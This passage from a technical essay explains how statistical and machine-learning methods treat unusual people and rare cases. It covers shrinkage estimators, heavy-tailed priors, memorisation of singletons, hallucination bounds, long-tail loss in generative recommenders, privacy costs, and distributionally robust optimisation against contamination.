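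Efron and Morris's remedy is the limited-translation estimator, which moves each person's observation to the James-Stein estimate, but never by more than a fixed amount. With a limit of 0.68 standard deviations of the noise, the method keeps 80% of the expected reduction in squared error from shrinkage. The largest expected squared error for any one player falls from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 without shrinkage. This limit changed the James-Stein estimates for only seven players, the four with the highest early averages and the three with the lowest.

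| Method | Clemente (later hit .346) | Munson (later hit .316) | Total squared error, relative to own early averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own early average | .400 | .178 | 100% |
| James-Stein | .290 | .244 | 29% |
| Limited translation, 90% of saving kept | .334 | .233 | 26% |
| Limited translation, 80% of saving kept | .351 | .218 | 33% |

Both versions greatly improved the prediction for Clemente but worsened the one for Thurman Munson, who had the largest error of any player under all four methods. Munson had an early average of .178 and then hit .316, so his estimate needed more shrinkage. Limiting the shrinkage improves predictions for people who really are unusual, but worsens them for people who only look unusual because of a few unlucky records.

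Forty-five at-bats were too few to tell which kind of case each player was. Efron and Morris expected Clemente to be exceptional because of his performance in earlier years, which the formula did not use. An analyst who used those earlier years could have shrunk his average towards those of other outstanding hitters, or towards his own past record. How well borrowing works for an unusual person therefore depends heavily on which people the model borrows from.

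### Heavy-tailed priors

A prior is the distribution that a model assumes for people's true values before it sees their records. The normal prior shrinks everyone by the same fraction because it makes very large true values almost impossible. A Cauchy prior, which has a tail index of 1, makes them much more common. It has no variance, so a scale describes its width. With a scale of 1, half of all people lie within 1 of the centre. About 10% lie more than 6 from the centre, compared with about two in a billion under a normal prior with variance 1.

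With a noise variance of 1 and both priors centred on 0, the estimates are as follows.

| Observed value | Estimate, normal prior with variance 1 | Estimate, Cauchy prior with scale 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 5.65 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.80 |

Tweedie's formula explains the difference. Let m(x) be the density of observed values across all people, noise included. The expected true value of someone observed at x is

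x + σ² × (the slope of log m at x).

Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, give a short proof. The density m(x) is an average of normal curves centred on people's true values θ. Differentiating each curve multiplies it by (θ - x)/σ², so m′(x)/m(x) equals the expected value of (θ - x)/σ² given x. Rearranging gives the formula.

If m falls steeply around x, there are many more people just below x than just above it. Noise is then more likely to have pushed someone observed at x up from below than down from above, so the estimate should be lower than x. Under the normal prior, m is a normal density with variance 2, and the slope of its logarithm is -x/2. The correction is -3 at x = 6 and grows in size as x increases. Under the Cauchy prior, m falls roughly as 1/x², so the slope of its logarithm is about -2/x. The exact correction at x = 6 is -0.35,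 and it approaches zero as x increases.

An analyst can apply the formula without choosing a prior, since it requires only the density of the observations, which can be estimated from the data. But the analyst must estimate the slope at the extremes, which is difficult because there are few observations there.

The Cauchy prior also improves the baseball predictions. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2011) matched its width to that of the normal prior, so that both put half of all players within the same distance of the average. Clemente's prediction rose from .290 to .314, and the total squared error fell by 5%. As with limited translation, Munson's prediction got worse, from .245 to .238. A 5% improvement among 18 players, one of them chosen for being extreme, is weak evidence that the Cauchy prior is better in general.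 The evidence for borrowing of any kind is stronger, since predicting the group average for everyone gave about a third of the error of using the players' own early averages.

Pericchi and Pérez also show that changing the prior can be equivalent to changing how errors are weighted. The best estimate under a Cauchy prior with ordinary squared error is also the best estimate under a normal prior if errors on people far from the average get a suitably larger weight. A developer who believes extreme people are rare but cares more about errors on them can therefore end up with the same estimates as one who believes they are common.

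Behavioural data often consist of counts, for which the noise grows with the true value, so the correction no longer vanishes. If a count has Poisson noise and the prior has a tail index a, a large count y gives an estimate of about y - a. *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data* (2019) finds that the correction disappears entirely only if the prior's tail is as heavy as that of an improper prior, one whose total probability is infinite. The correction hardly matters in practice, since with an index of 1.5 a count of 1,000 gives an estimate of about 998.5.

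A more serious limitation is that a heavy-tailed prior reduces bias for an extreme person by giving other people's data little weight. *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) proves that, for a class of such priors, the expected squared error for a very extreme case approaches that of the raw observation. For someone with a true value of 6 and one noisy record, such a prior therefore avoids a large bias but does little to reduce the noise.

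The prior also treats real and false extremes alike. Bhadra and Polson argue that heavy-tailed priors limit the damage from a corrupted record, but these priors actually limit the correction to the record. In the example above, a mistaken entry of 1,000 would give an estimate of almost 1,000 under the Cauchy prior and 500 under the normal one. The Cauchy prior suits genuine extremes, but contaminated records need a noise model that allows for large errors.

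Bhadra and Polson compare two ways of borrowing information when estimating values for geographical areas. One smooths each area's estimate towards those of its neighbours. The other uses a horseshoe prior, which has a sharp peak at the centre and heavy tails, so it shrinks most estimates strongly towards the model's predictions and leaves a few almost unchanged. On lip-cancer data from Scotland, smoothing gave the best predictions for districts left out of the fitting, but the horseshoe prior revealed exceptional districts that smoothing had hidden. In their theory, smoothing does better when neighbouring areas are alike, and the horseshoe does better when a few areas differ sharply. For models of people, this suggests borrowing from similar users when there are enough of them, and shrinking less when a person's own records strongly conflict with theirs.

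The evidence from recommender systems is mixed. Lakshminarayanan, Bouchard and Archambeau (2011), in *Robust Bayesian Matrix Factorisation*, recommend a heavy-tailed Student-t prior for the user and item vectors. But *Bayesian Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (2014) found in its experiments that such priors did not improve performance, whereas performance did improve when the amount of noise could differ for each user and item. A gain limited to a small share of users could easily go unnoticed in an overall accuracy score, so this result does not settle whether heavy-tailed priors help rare people.

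### How unusual are most people?

If most people combine common tastes with some unusual ones, borrowing can help model nearly everyone. In *Anatomy of the Long Tail*, Goel, Broder and colleagues (2010) studied how far individuals stray from popular items. Their data included nearly 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by about 430,000 Netflix users, each with at least ten ratings. They asked how many of these users a large DVD shop could have satisfied with the 3,000 most popular films, which received 87% of the ratings.

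Only 11% of Netflix users had rated nothing outside the 3,000 most popular films. Among Yahoo music users, 5% had rated nothing outside the 50,000 most popular songs, which is roughly the stock of a large shop. Most Netflix users also liked some of the more obscure films, with 85% giving at least one film outside the 3,000 four or more stars out of five.

The 11% figure partly reflects how many films people rated. Someone who picked ten films at random, in proportion to each film's popularity, would have about a 25% chance of staying within the 3,000. For 230 films, about the number the average user had rated, the chance is practically zero. Almost any heavy user will therefore rate at least one film outside the 3,000, whatever their tastes.

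A comparison with random choice avoids this problem. Goel and colleagues simulated users who rated as many items as real users did, but chose the items at random in proportion to popularity, without repeats. They then counted the users who had at least 90% of their rated items among the most popular.

| | Netflix, 3,000 films | Yahoo Music, 50,000 songs |
|---|---|---|
| Real users with every rating among these items | 11% | 5% |
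| Real users with at least 90% of ratings among them | 63% | 32% |
| Simulated users with at least 90% of ratings among them | 14% | about 0% |

Real users were therefore much more likely than simulated ones to keep mostly to popular items. Since both groups gave roughly the same share of their ratings to obscure items overall, most of the real users' ratings of obscure items must have come from a smaller group of people. Goel and colleagues conclude that nearly everyone chooses obscure items sometimes, but some people lean towards popular items and others towards obscure ones. The data support the view that most people make some unusual choices, but they do not rule out people whose choices are all unusual.

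Netflix users may also not be typical. People dissatisfied with ordinary shops had more reason to join, and Netflix's recommendations may have led users to obscure films. Goel and colleagues think these explanations are less likely because web searches and browsing show similar patterns.

The study measured how popular people's choices were, not how closely they resembled other people's choices. A fan of obscure horror films may share that taste with ten thousand other users, whose ratings would be very useful to a recommender. The study therefore cannot show how well a model would predict the unusual part of a person's taste. That would require measuring the model's accuracy for niche users. If no one else shares the unusual part of someone's taste, the only useful evidence about it is in that person's own records.

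## The case for storing rare cases individually

A person's own records may contain only one example of an unusual taste. Standard statistical practice discourages fitting a lone record that matches no wider pattern, because it may be noise. But neural networks that classify images commonly fit 95% to 100% of their training examples, including mislabelled ones, even when they get only 50% to 80% of new examples right. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, suggested that this happens because a learner on long-tailed data loses measurable accuracy if it does not fit the examples it has seen only once.

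### The price of an unfitted singleton

Feldman's model divides the data into many subpopulations, each with a single correct label. In a set of bird photographs, a subpopulation might be one species seen from below. For a film service, it might be people who like both opera and wrestling, and the label might be whether they would enjoy a certain film. A subpopulation's frequency α is the probability that the next record comes from it. The learner receives n labelled records without knowing in advance which subpopulations are common, and then has to label new records.

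A singleton is a subpopulation that appears exactly once among the n records. Feldman proves that for any learner

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ1 × (expected number of singletons that the trained model labels wrongly).

The full theorem adds similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on. The coefficient τ1 is the price of each unfitted singleton:

τ1 = E[α²(1 - α)^(n-1)] / E[α(1 - α)^(n-1)],

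where E is the average over subpopulations. A subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 - α)^(n-1), so by Bayes' rule τ1 is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once.

The proof assumes that labels are independent of frequencies. A singleton's label therefore doesn't indicate how common its subpopulation is, so each singleton's subpopulation has the same expected share of future records, τ1. A model that mislabels the singleton also mislabels that share. The best possible learner repeats the observed label for every subpopulation in the data and picks the most likely label for the rest. Each singleton that another learner mislabels adds τ1 to its expected error, relative to the best learner's.

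### A worked example

Suppose there are 10,000 records and two equally likely labels. In a long-tailed population, each of five tiers supplies 20% of the records:

- 20 subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 100
- 200 with a frequency of 1 in 1,000
- 2,000 with a frequency of 1 in 10,000
- 20,000 with a frequency of 1 in 100,000
- 200,000 with a frequency of 1 in a million

A second population has no subpopulations of intermediate frequency. It has 55 with a frequency of 1 in 100 each, which make up 55% of the records, and 4.5 million with a frequency of 1 in ten million each, which make up the other 45%.

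| | Long-tailed population | Population with no middle |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of singletons | 4,526 | 4,496 |
| Average frequency of a singleton (τ1) | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Lowest achievable error | 22.6% | 22.5% |
| Extra error from guessing the singletons' labels | 4.7 points | 0.02 points |

The two samples contain almost the same number of singletons, but ignoring them adds about 200 times as much error in the long-tailed population. In the long-tailed sample, singletons from subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 make up only 16% of all singletons but account for 78% of the added error. The learner cannot distinguish them from the one-in-a-million cases, because each has appeared once, so it has to fit every singleton to fit the ones that matter.

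The argument therefore depends on whether a good share of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman's example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 records and two labels, guessing on the singletons adds 4 percentage points to an unavoidable error of 8.5%.

Fitting a record does not always require memorising it. Feldman measures memorisation by training with and without the record:

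P(correct label when the record is in the training data) - P(correct label when it is not).

If other people's records already predict a person's label, training on that person's own record barely changes the prediction, so there is no reason to store it. The case for storing records individually therefore applies only to labels that other people's records can't predict.

Real records seldom repeat exactly, so storing one helps only if the model extends its label to similar records. Feldman accounts for this by multiplying the added error from not storing rare records by a factor between 0 and 1, which measures how far the model extends their labels. In follow-up experiments on standard image collections, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that the memorised examples were a mixture of errors, outliers and correctly labelled but unusual pictures. Removing them from the training data significantly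 lowered accuracy on new pictures, which supports the theory for images. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* cautions that it is unclear how closely some of the field's theoretical settings resemble typical data sets.

### Estimating what the data leave out

Singletons are also evidence about subpopulations that have not appeared at all. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is

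probability that the next record comes from an unseen subpopulation ≈ number of singletons / n.

A subpopulation of frequency α contributes α(1 - α)^n to the expected unseen probability and α(1 - α)^(n-1) to the expected share of singletons. These terms differ only by a factor of 1 - α, which is almost 1 for rare subpopulations. For common ones, both terms are almost zero.

Nearly 95% of WildChat users held just one conversation, and by this estimate the next conversation has about a 53% chance of coming from a user who is not in the data. The figure is only rough, because the calculation treats conversations as independent draws and one person's conversations probably cluster in time.

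Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the Good-Turing estimate to explain why language models state plausible falsehoods. In their simplest setting, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. Birthdays come close to this. With probability at least 99%, the share of a model's responses that are wrong is at least

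s - 2/w - (35 + 6 log N)/√N - δ.

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered only once in the data, and w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model and the training distribution produce responses whose probability under the model exceeds a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

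If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the bound is about 18% for 100 million training examples, less δ. With one million examples it falls below 8%, and with 10,000 it gives no information.

A model can be right about every fact that appears once and still have an error rate close to s. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of this work that *Nature* published, describes one such algorithm, which memorises every answer in the data and guesses the rest at the right rate. All its errors therefore concern facts missing from the data. Facts that appear once matter in the bound because their number indicates how many others are missing.

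In simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that errors rise roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the errors in some runs but made calibration worse. A model can also avoid the errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it has no record, but this too makes it miscalibrated as the bound defines it.

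The result applies only partly to people. For a person, the counterpart of a fact is the answer to one question, such as whether Maria likes coriander. Unlike a birthday, that answer may change. If Maria appears once in the data, the model can store it, but all her other answers are still unseen. If they were as arbitrary as birthdays, the model could only guess them. Most tastes are more predictable, because people who like one opera tend to like others. Kalai and colleagues note that language models rarely make errors on country capitals, which appear many times in the data, and their theory also predicts few errors on learnable patterns such as grammar. For people, then, the bound applies to the part of someone's answers that nothing else predicts, and a count of singletons does not measure the size of that part.

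### Tail items in generative recommenders

Recommender systems offer a practical test of whether models that rely on shared patterns lose rare cases. A generative recommender gives each item a code of a few tokens instead of learning a vector for it, and similar items often have codes that begin alike. A single model then generates the code of the item a user is likely to choose next.

*Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, MiniOneRec and TIGER, on Amazon purchases and LastFM music. It defined tail items as the 80% of items with the fewest training records. These items were the correct answer in 51% to 64% of the tests.

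The models lose tail items during beam search and again when choosing the final top ten. Beam search builds codes token by token and keeps only the most probable beginnings. A beginning's probability is the sum over all items that share it. Suppose forty popular items with a probability of 0.5% each share one beginning, and a tail item with a probability of 3% is the only item with another. If the search can keep only one beginning, it keeps the popular group's, which totals 20%, and drops the tail item. With a beam of 50 items, only 5.2% to 11.9% of the correct tail items survived. On the Amazon data, widening the beam to 75 kept 66 more correct tail items in one category and 63 more in the other, but the number in the final top ten changed by only one in each.

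The second loss comes in ranking. Huang and colleagues gave the model 25 extra tail items for each user, choosing those that other users had most often combined with items in that user's history. This added 98 to 159 correct tail items in each test, but the model ranked at most 9 of them in its top ten.

*Echoes in Filter Bubble* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the low scores to training. Each training step raises the probability of the correct item's tokens and lowers that of the others. Tokens that belong mainly to tail items are seldom correct, so training mostly lowers their probability. In the three generative recommenders studied, popular items filled more than 97% of the recommendation lists. One of the three was tested at several sizes, and increasing its underlying language model from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did not reduce the bias.

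Huang and colleagues' repair stores which items occur together. It leaves the trained model unchanged and works as follows:

1. For each pair of items, count the training users who chose both.
2. Add up these counts over the items in the user's history, and add the 25 highest-scoring tail items that the beam missed.
3. Rank all 75 candidates by the model's own score plus a weighted co-occurrence score, which only tail items receive.
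4. Keep the model's first choice in first place.

| Data and model | Correct tail items in the 50-item beam | Correct tail items added | Of those, in the model's own top ten | Correct tail items in the top ten, before and after the full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial, MiniOneRec | 11.9% | 135 | 0 | 3.7%, 7.1% |
| Amazon office, MiniOneRec | 10.5% | 159 | 9 | 5.7%, 8.2% |
| LastFM, MiniOneRec | 8.0% | 98 | 6 | 7.9%, 17.2% |
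| LastFM, TIGER | 5.2% | 107 | 0 | 3.9%, 17.2% |

The top-ten hit rate over all items rose in three of the four tests and fell by an insignificant 0.1 points in the fourth. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the items in the counts used for ranking, nearly all of the gain disappeared, so the gain depended on the specific pairs rather than a general bonus for obscure items. A trained retrieval model used in place of the raw counts found far fewer of the missing items. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because the model blends each tail item with its popular neighbours. Shrinkage makes estimates less accurate for an unusual person in a similar way. Even after the repair, the lists missed more than four-fifths of the correct tail items.

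Huang and colleagues grouped their main results by item popularity and did not measure how unusual each user was, so this evidence concerns tail items rather than rare people. The repair also stores pairs of items rather than people, so it still relies on data from the few other people who chose both items. For a rare person, it would help with the parts of their taste that at least a few others share. The study does show that a model trained on shared patterns can miss specific associations that a simple table of counts retains.

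### Stored errors

A learner that fits every singleton also fits the mislabelled ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that mislabelled examples and useful examples from rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training. Feldman extends the theorem to this case by multiplying the loss from each unfitted singleton by a margin, which is the probability that its observed label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. In the worked example, if 10% of labels are wrong, the margin is 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8, and the loss from guessing falls from 4.7 points to about 3.8. Storing the singletons is still worthwhile, but the benefit disappears as the error rate approaches one half.

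Storing a wrong label also does less damage than including an extreme record in an average. In Feldman's model, a wrong label affects only predictions for its own subpopulation, while the WildChat account with about 34,000 conversations could shift the sample mean for everyone.

The theorem is less useful for extreme preferences, because it counts each prediction as either right or wrong. That works for a label such as "likes opera", but the strength of a preference is a quantity, and a single measurement of it contains noise. Storing the measurement exactly means applying no shrinkage, which increases the expected error for most people. For quantities, the argument supports keeping the individual record and giving it some weight, but it does not show that the model should reproduce the record exactly.

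### The cost of privacy

Memorisation may also let an attacker work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The standard protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. In the weak form that Feldman analyses, changing one person's label can raise the probability of any prediction to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small constant. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

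For a singleton whose label is equally likely to be any of ten, this caps the probability that the model predicts the right label. With ε = 1 and the constant set to zero, the cap is e/10, or about 27%, compared with 10% for a pure guess. If the subpopulation has two records, the cap rises to e²/10, or about 74%, and with three records it exceeds 100% and has no effect. Privacy therefore limits accuracy most where the model has the fewest records.

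Feldman calculates the effect of limiting memorisation on two groups, each containing 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies and ten possible labels. Memorisation can raise the probability of a correct label by at most one half, a limit equivalent to an ε of about 1.8. In the group with 50,000 records, the limit adds 1.5 percentage points to a lowest achievable error of 1.8%. In the group with 10,000, it adds 3.5 points to a lowest achievable error of 11.3%. If one data set contains both groups, the same protection adds more than twice as many points to the smaller group's error.

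Experiments from the same period are consistent with the calculation. Feldman cites Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), who found that differential privacy reduced accuracy more for poorly represented groups. He also cites a 2017 comparison in which it lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Feldman expected better techniques to close some of this gap, but his theorem implies that part of it will remain on long-tailed data. He suggests that developers could use a weaker privacy setting for some groups if the gain in accuracy justified the added risk. Members of those groups would then have less protection than everyone else, even though a model that depends on a single record of someone already reveals more about that person.

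### People who are not in the data

Storing individual records does not help with kinds of people who are missing from the data. In the long-tailed example, about 45% of future records come from unseen subpopulations, so even a model that stores everything is wrong 22.6% of the time. This error is nearly five times the 4.7 points that storing the singletons removes. With ten times as many records, about 25% of future records would still come from unseen subpopulations. Huang and colleagues report the same limit for their repair, which does not help with a newly added item that nobody has yet combined with another.

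New combinations may be a partial exception. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare features it has memorised separately. For example, a recommender that had stored one person's taste for opera from a single region and another's taste for silent wrestling films might serve a newcomer who likes both. It would first need some sign that the newcomer likes either, which could come from a few early choices, a direct question, or a long interview like those used to build some digital twins.

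## The case for giving the worst-served people more weight

Training usually minimises the average loss. When a model cannot fit everyone, a small improvement for most people therefore reduces that loss more than a large improvement for a few. Some researchers propose minimising the loss of the worst-served share of people instead. In the earlier example, a change raised the mean score by slightly helping 99% of users, but lowered the score of the rest to zero. A developer who looks at the worst-served 1% would reject that change.

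In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) connect this aim with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours whatever arrangement makes the worst-off group best off. They note that critics object to the principle's extreme aversion to risk. A developer can soften it by counting a larger share of people as worst-served.

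### Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk of a loss L at level α, or CVaR, is the average loss among the share α of people with the highest losses. At α = 100% it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the largest loss. It also equals the smallest value, over all numbers η, of

η + E[(L - η)+] / α,

where (L - η)+ is L - η if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The best η is the loss that only a share α of people exceed. This "dual" formula shows which records gain weight in training. Records with losses below η get no weight, and those above it get 1/α times their usual weight, which is 100 times for α = 1%.

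In the earlier example, 99% of people have the value 0 and 1% have the value 100. Suppose a model has to predict the same value for everyone, and the loss is squared error.

| Worst-served share α | Best prediction | Loss for the 99% | Loss for the 1% | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 9,801 | 99 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 8,100 | 180 |
| 2% or less | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Predictions for the minority improve, but predictions for everyone else get much worse, because no single number suits both groups. If the model had enough information to predict 0 for the 99% and 100 for the 1%, every α would lead to the same model. The objective therefore matters only when fitting some people better means fitting others worse. It does little for a network that already fits nearly all its training examples, since few of them still have high losses.

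The calculation should also average each person's losses before it ranks people. If it ranked conversations instead, the worst 1% could come mostly from one WildChat account, which has about 34,000 conversations, or roughly 0.7% of the collection.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

CVaR is one case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model to reduce its highest average loss across all reweightings of the data within some limit. For CVaR, the limit is that no record may have more than 1/α times its usual weight.

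This protects groups that nobody has labelled. If a group's share is at least α, one permitted reweighting gives its members equal weight and everyone else none, so the group's average loss cannot exceed the CVaR. The developer needs to know only a lower bound on the group's share.

Hashimoto and colleagues use a different limit. If w is a record's new weight divided by its usual one, the average of (w - 1)² may be at most (1/α - 1)². The dual formula, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) give it in *DORO*, is the smallest value over η of

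η + √(1 + (1/α - 1)²) × √E[((L - η)+)²].

Records below η again get no weight, but those above it get weight proportional to L - η, so the worst records count most. Putting all the weight on a share s of the records makes the average of (w - 1)² equal to 1/s - 1. With α = 1%, the limit therefore allows all the weight to fall on about one record in 9,800. This protects very small groups, but also makes the method sensitive to a few bad records.

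### Users who leave

Hashimoto and colleagues studied services that retrain on their own users' data. If a service works badly for a minority group, some members of that group leave. The next model then has less data about the group and may serve those who remain even worse. They model a group's number of users in the next round as the current number times the share who stay, plus new arrivals. The share who stay falls as the group's loss rises.

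Even two groups that start at equal size can become unequal. Suppose one group has the value -1 and the other has 1, the service predicts the average of its users' values, and a share e^(-loss) of each group stays. With equal numbers, the prediction is 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger, the prediction moves towards it and more of its members stay. Near the balanced point, the imbalance grows by about 10% each round (a factor of 3/e), and eventually the service fits only one group.

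In their main experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues tested autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets, with varying shares in African-American English and Standard American English. Online workers retyped tweets with a system's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers then used 1,000 of these responses to simulate how the user base would change. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while both fell slightly for the majority. The retention figures rest on workers' stated intentions, and the researchers assigned dialects to workers regardless of how the workers themselves wrote.

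Workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The training loss did not reflect this difference. A method that finds the people with the highest losses can therefore overlook those for whom an error matters most.

### Max-min training from human feedback

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to chatbots in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first showed how a single reward model fails a minority. GPT-4 simulated the raters, who belonged to two groups with different preferences.

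| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Overall accuracy, weighted by group size, is about 69% in both the first and last rows, so the average does not show the minority's 28-point loss.

Their remedy has two stages. The first sorts raters into a chosen number of clusters, each with its own reward model. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains all of that rater's comparisons, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats. With two groups, this placed every simulated rater correctly after four rounds. The second stage trains the chatbot, updating it at each step to raise the average reward of the cluster where that average is lowest. In one pair of groups, the resulting chatbot beat the starting model in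 57.5% and 60.0% of comparisons. With a single reward model and a 10:1 ratio, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. The test used only 50 prompts, so small differences may be noise.

The second stage ignores the size of the clusters, so a cluster of three careless raters can direct training as much as one of three thousand sincere raters. An unusual person without a cluster of their own gets the reward model of the best-fitting cluster. Scores from different clusters also need a common zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding 10 to every score in a cluster changes none of its predicted choices, but it could stop that cluster from ever counting as the worst-served.

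Later work has looked for methods that need less computation or are more selective. *MPO* (2025) describes max-min training as unstable, because it balances competing objectives, and computationally demanding, because it needs several reward models. It proposes combining preferences after training instead. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate reward model for each country and gives less weight to preferences that depart strongly from the majority's.

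### Errors also have high losses

The main objection to all these methods is that wrong labels, scripts and careless answers can produce high losses, just as unusual tastes can. DRO gives more weight to records with high losses, which robust statistics would downweight.

Suppose 10,000 records all have the value 0, except for one mistaken entry of one million. The median is 0. Minimising the average squared error gives a prediction of 100 for everyone. Minimising the worst-served objective, CVaR at α = 1%, gives 10,000, so the mistaken entry moves the prediction 1/α = 100 times as far.

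Zhai and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They trained a small network on 5,049 records from COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Both forms of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, even for the worst-served demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. The researchers then removed the 200 records with the highest losses, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, DRO became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the labels badly damaged DRO but barely affected ordinary training.

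The experiment shows that DRO is sensitive to high-loss records. It does not show that the 1,000 records were errors, and some may have described real people whom the first model fitted badly.

### Why a minority can look exactly like contamination

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged that an adversary could create a high-loss group resembling a minority. They left open whether a method could both protect unknown groups and withstand outliers.

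Let F0 be the distribution of the majority's records, M that of the minority's, and e the minority's share. The data then follow

(1 - e)F0 + eM.

This is Huber's contamination model with M as the contaminating distribution H, so the data are the same whether M describes real people or errors.

Suppose a method guarantees an answer within a distance r of the best answer for F0, no matter what a share e of the records contains. This guarantee covers the case where those records are errors that follow M. If the same records come from real people instead, the method's input is the same, so it gives the same answer. If the best answer for a population that includes these people is a distance D from the best answer for F0, the method's error is at least D - r.

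In the example population, the best prediction is 0 if the 1% are errors. If they are real people and the aim is to minimise the CVaR at α = 1%, the best prediction is 50. No method can guarantee a prediction less than 25 away from the best one in both cases. Collecting more data does not help, because both cases produce the same distribution of data at every sample size.

So a method guaranteed to withstand contamination of a share e of the data cannot also guarantee to keep a genuine minority of the same size, unless it has further information. It could still guess well, and the argument does not apply to minorities clearly larger than the contamination the method must withstand. But a rare person belongs to a very small minority, and even a low allowance for errors may be large enough to cover everyone like them.

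### Dropping the worst records first

Zhai and colleagues' method, DORO, combines DRO with trimming. Each training step takes a batch of records, drops the fraction ε with the highest losses, and applies DRO to the rest. Training therefore gives more weight to records the model fits badly, but leaves out those it fits worst.

| Accuracy for the worst-served group | COMPAS | CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | CivilComments (toxic comments) |
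|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |

DORO did better than CVaR on all three data sets, although the gain on COMPAS was under one point. Zhai and colleagues describe this as a positive answer to the question Hashimoto and colleagues left open. But they chose α, ε and the final model by checking accuracy on labelled groups, which is the kind of further information needed according to the argument above. When they tried to choose a model without group labels, none of their strategies worked well.

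The trimming also works only if errors have higher losses than minorities. If the 1% in the example population are real, DORO with ε = 1% drops all of them and predicts 0. With ε = 0.5% and α = 10%, it predicts about 5, compared with 10 without trimming. On CelebA, the best ε was 0.5%, and the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data. If that group had the highest losses, the method would have dropped more than half of it.

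Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst-served group's average loss is at most three times the loss that DORO minimises or 3σ√(ε/(1 - ε))/α, whichever is larger. Here α is the smallest group's share, ε is the contaminated fraction of the data, and σ² bounds the average squared loss. Suppose the smallest group has a loss of 100 per person and everyone else has none. Then σ is at least 100√α, and the second quantity is below 100 only if ε is less than about α/9. For a minority of 1%, the theorem is therefore informative only if contamination is below about 0.11%.

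### Asking the same person twice

Asking the same question more than once can separate mistakes from stable preferences. Suppose 1% of people sincerely hold an extreme view and always report it, and everyone else reports it by mistake 1% of the time. Someone who reports it once has about a 50% chance of being sincere. If mistakes are independent, that chance rises to about 99% for someone who reports it twice. Repetition does not detect a script that fills in the answers, or a person who reads the scale backwards both times.

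Some people have high losses because their answers vary, and giving them more weight won't make them predictable. If the errors in a person's two ratings of the same film are independent, half the average squared difference between such ratings estimates the lowest squared error any model could achieve. Recommender researchers call this limit the "magic barrier", and *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* describes a study that measured it among users of a commercial film site. Suppose one viewer's limit is 1.0 and the model's squared error for them is also 1.0, while another viewer's limit is 0 and the error is 0.8. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives priority to the first viewer, though a better model could help only the second. Ranking people by excess risk, the part of the loss that a better model could remove, would avoid this mistake.

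*I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) studied how consistently people rate films. A related patent application, *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems* (Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, 2011), reports that middling ratings are typically less consistent than extreme ones. This is some evidence against treating extreme ratings as errors.

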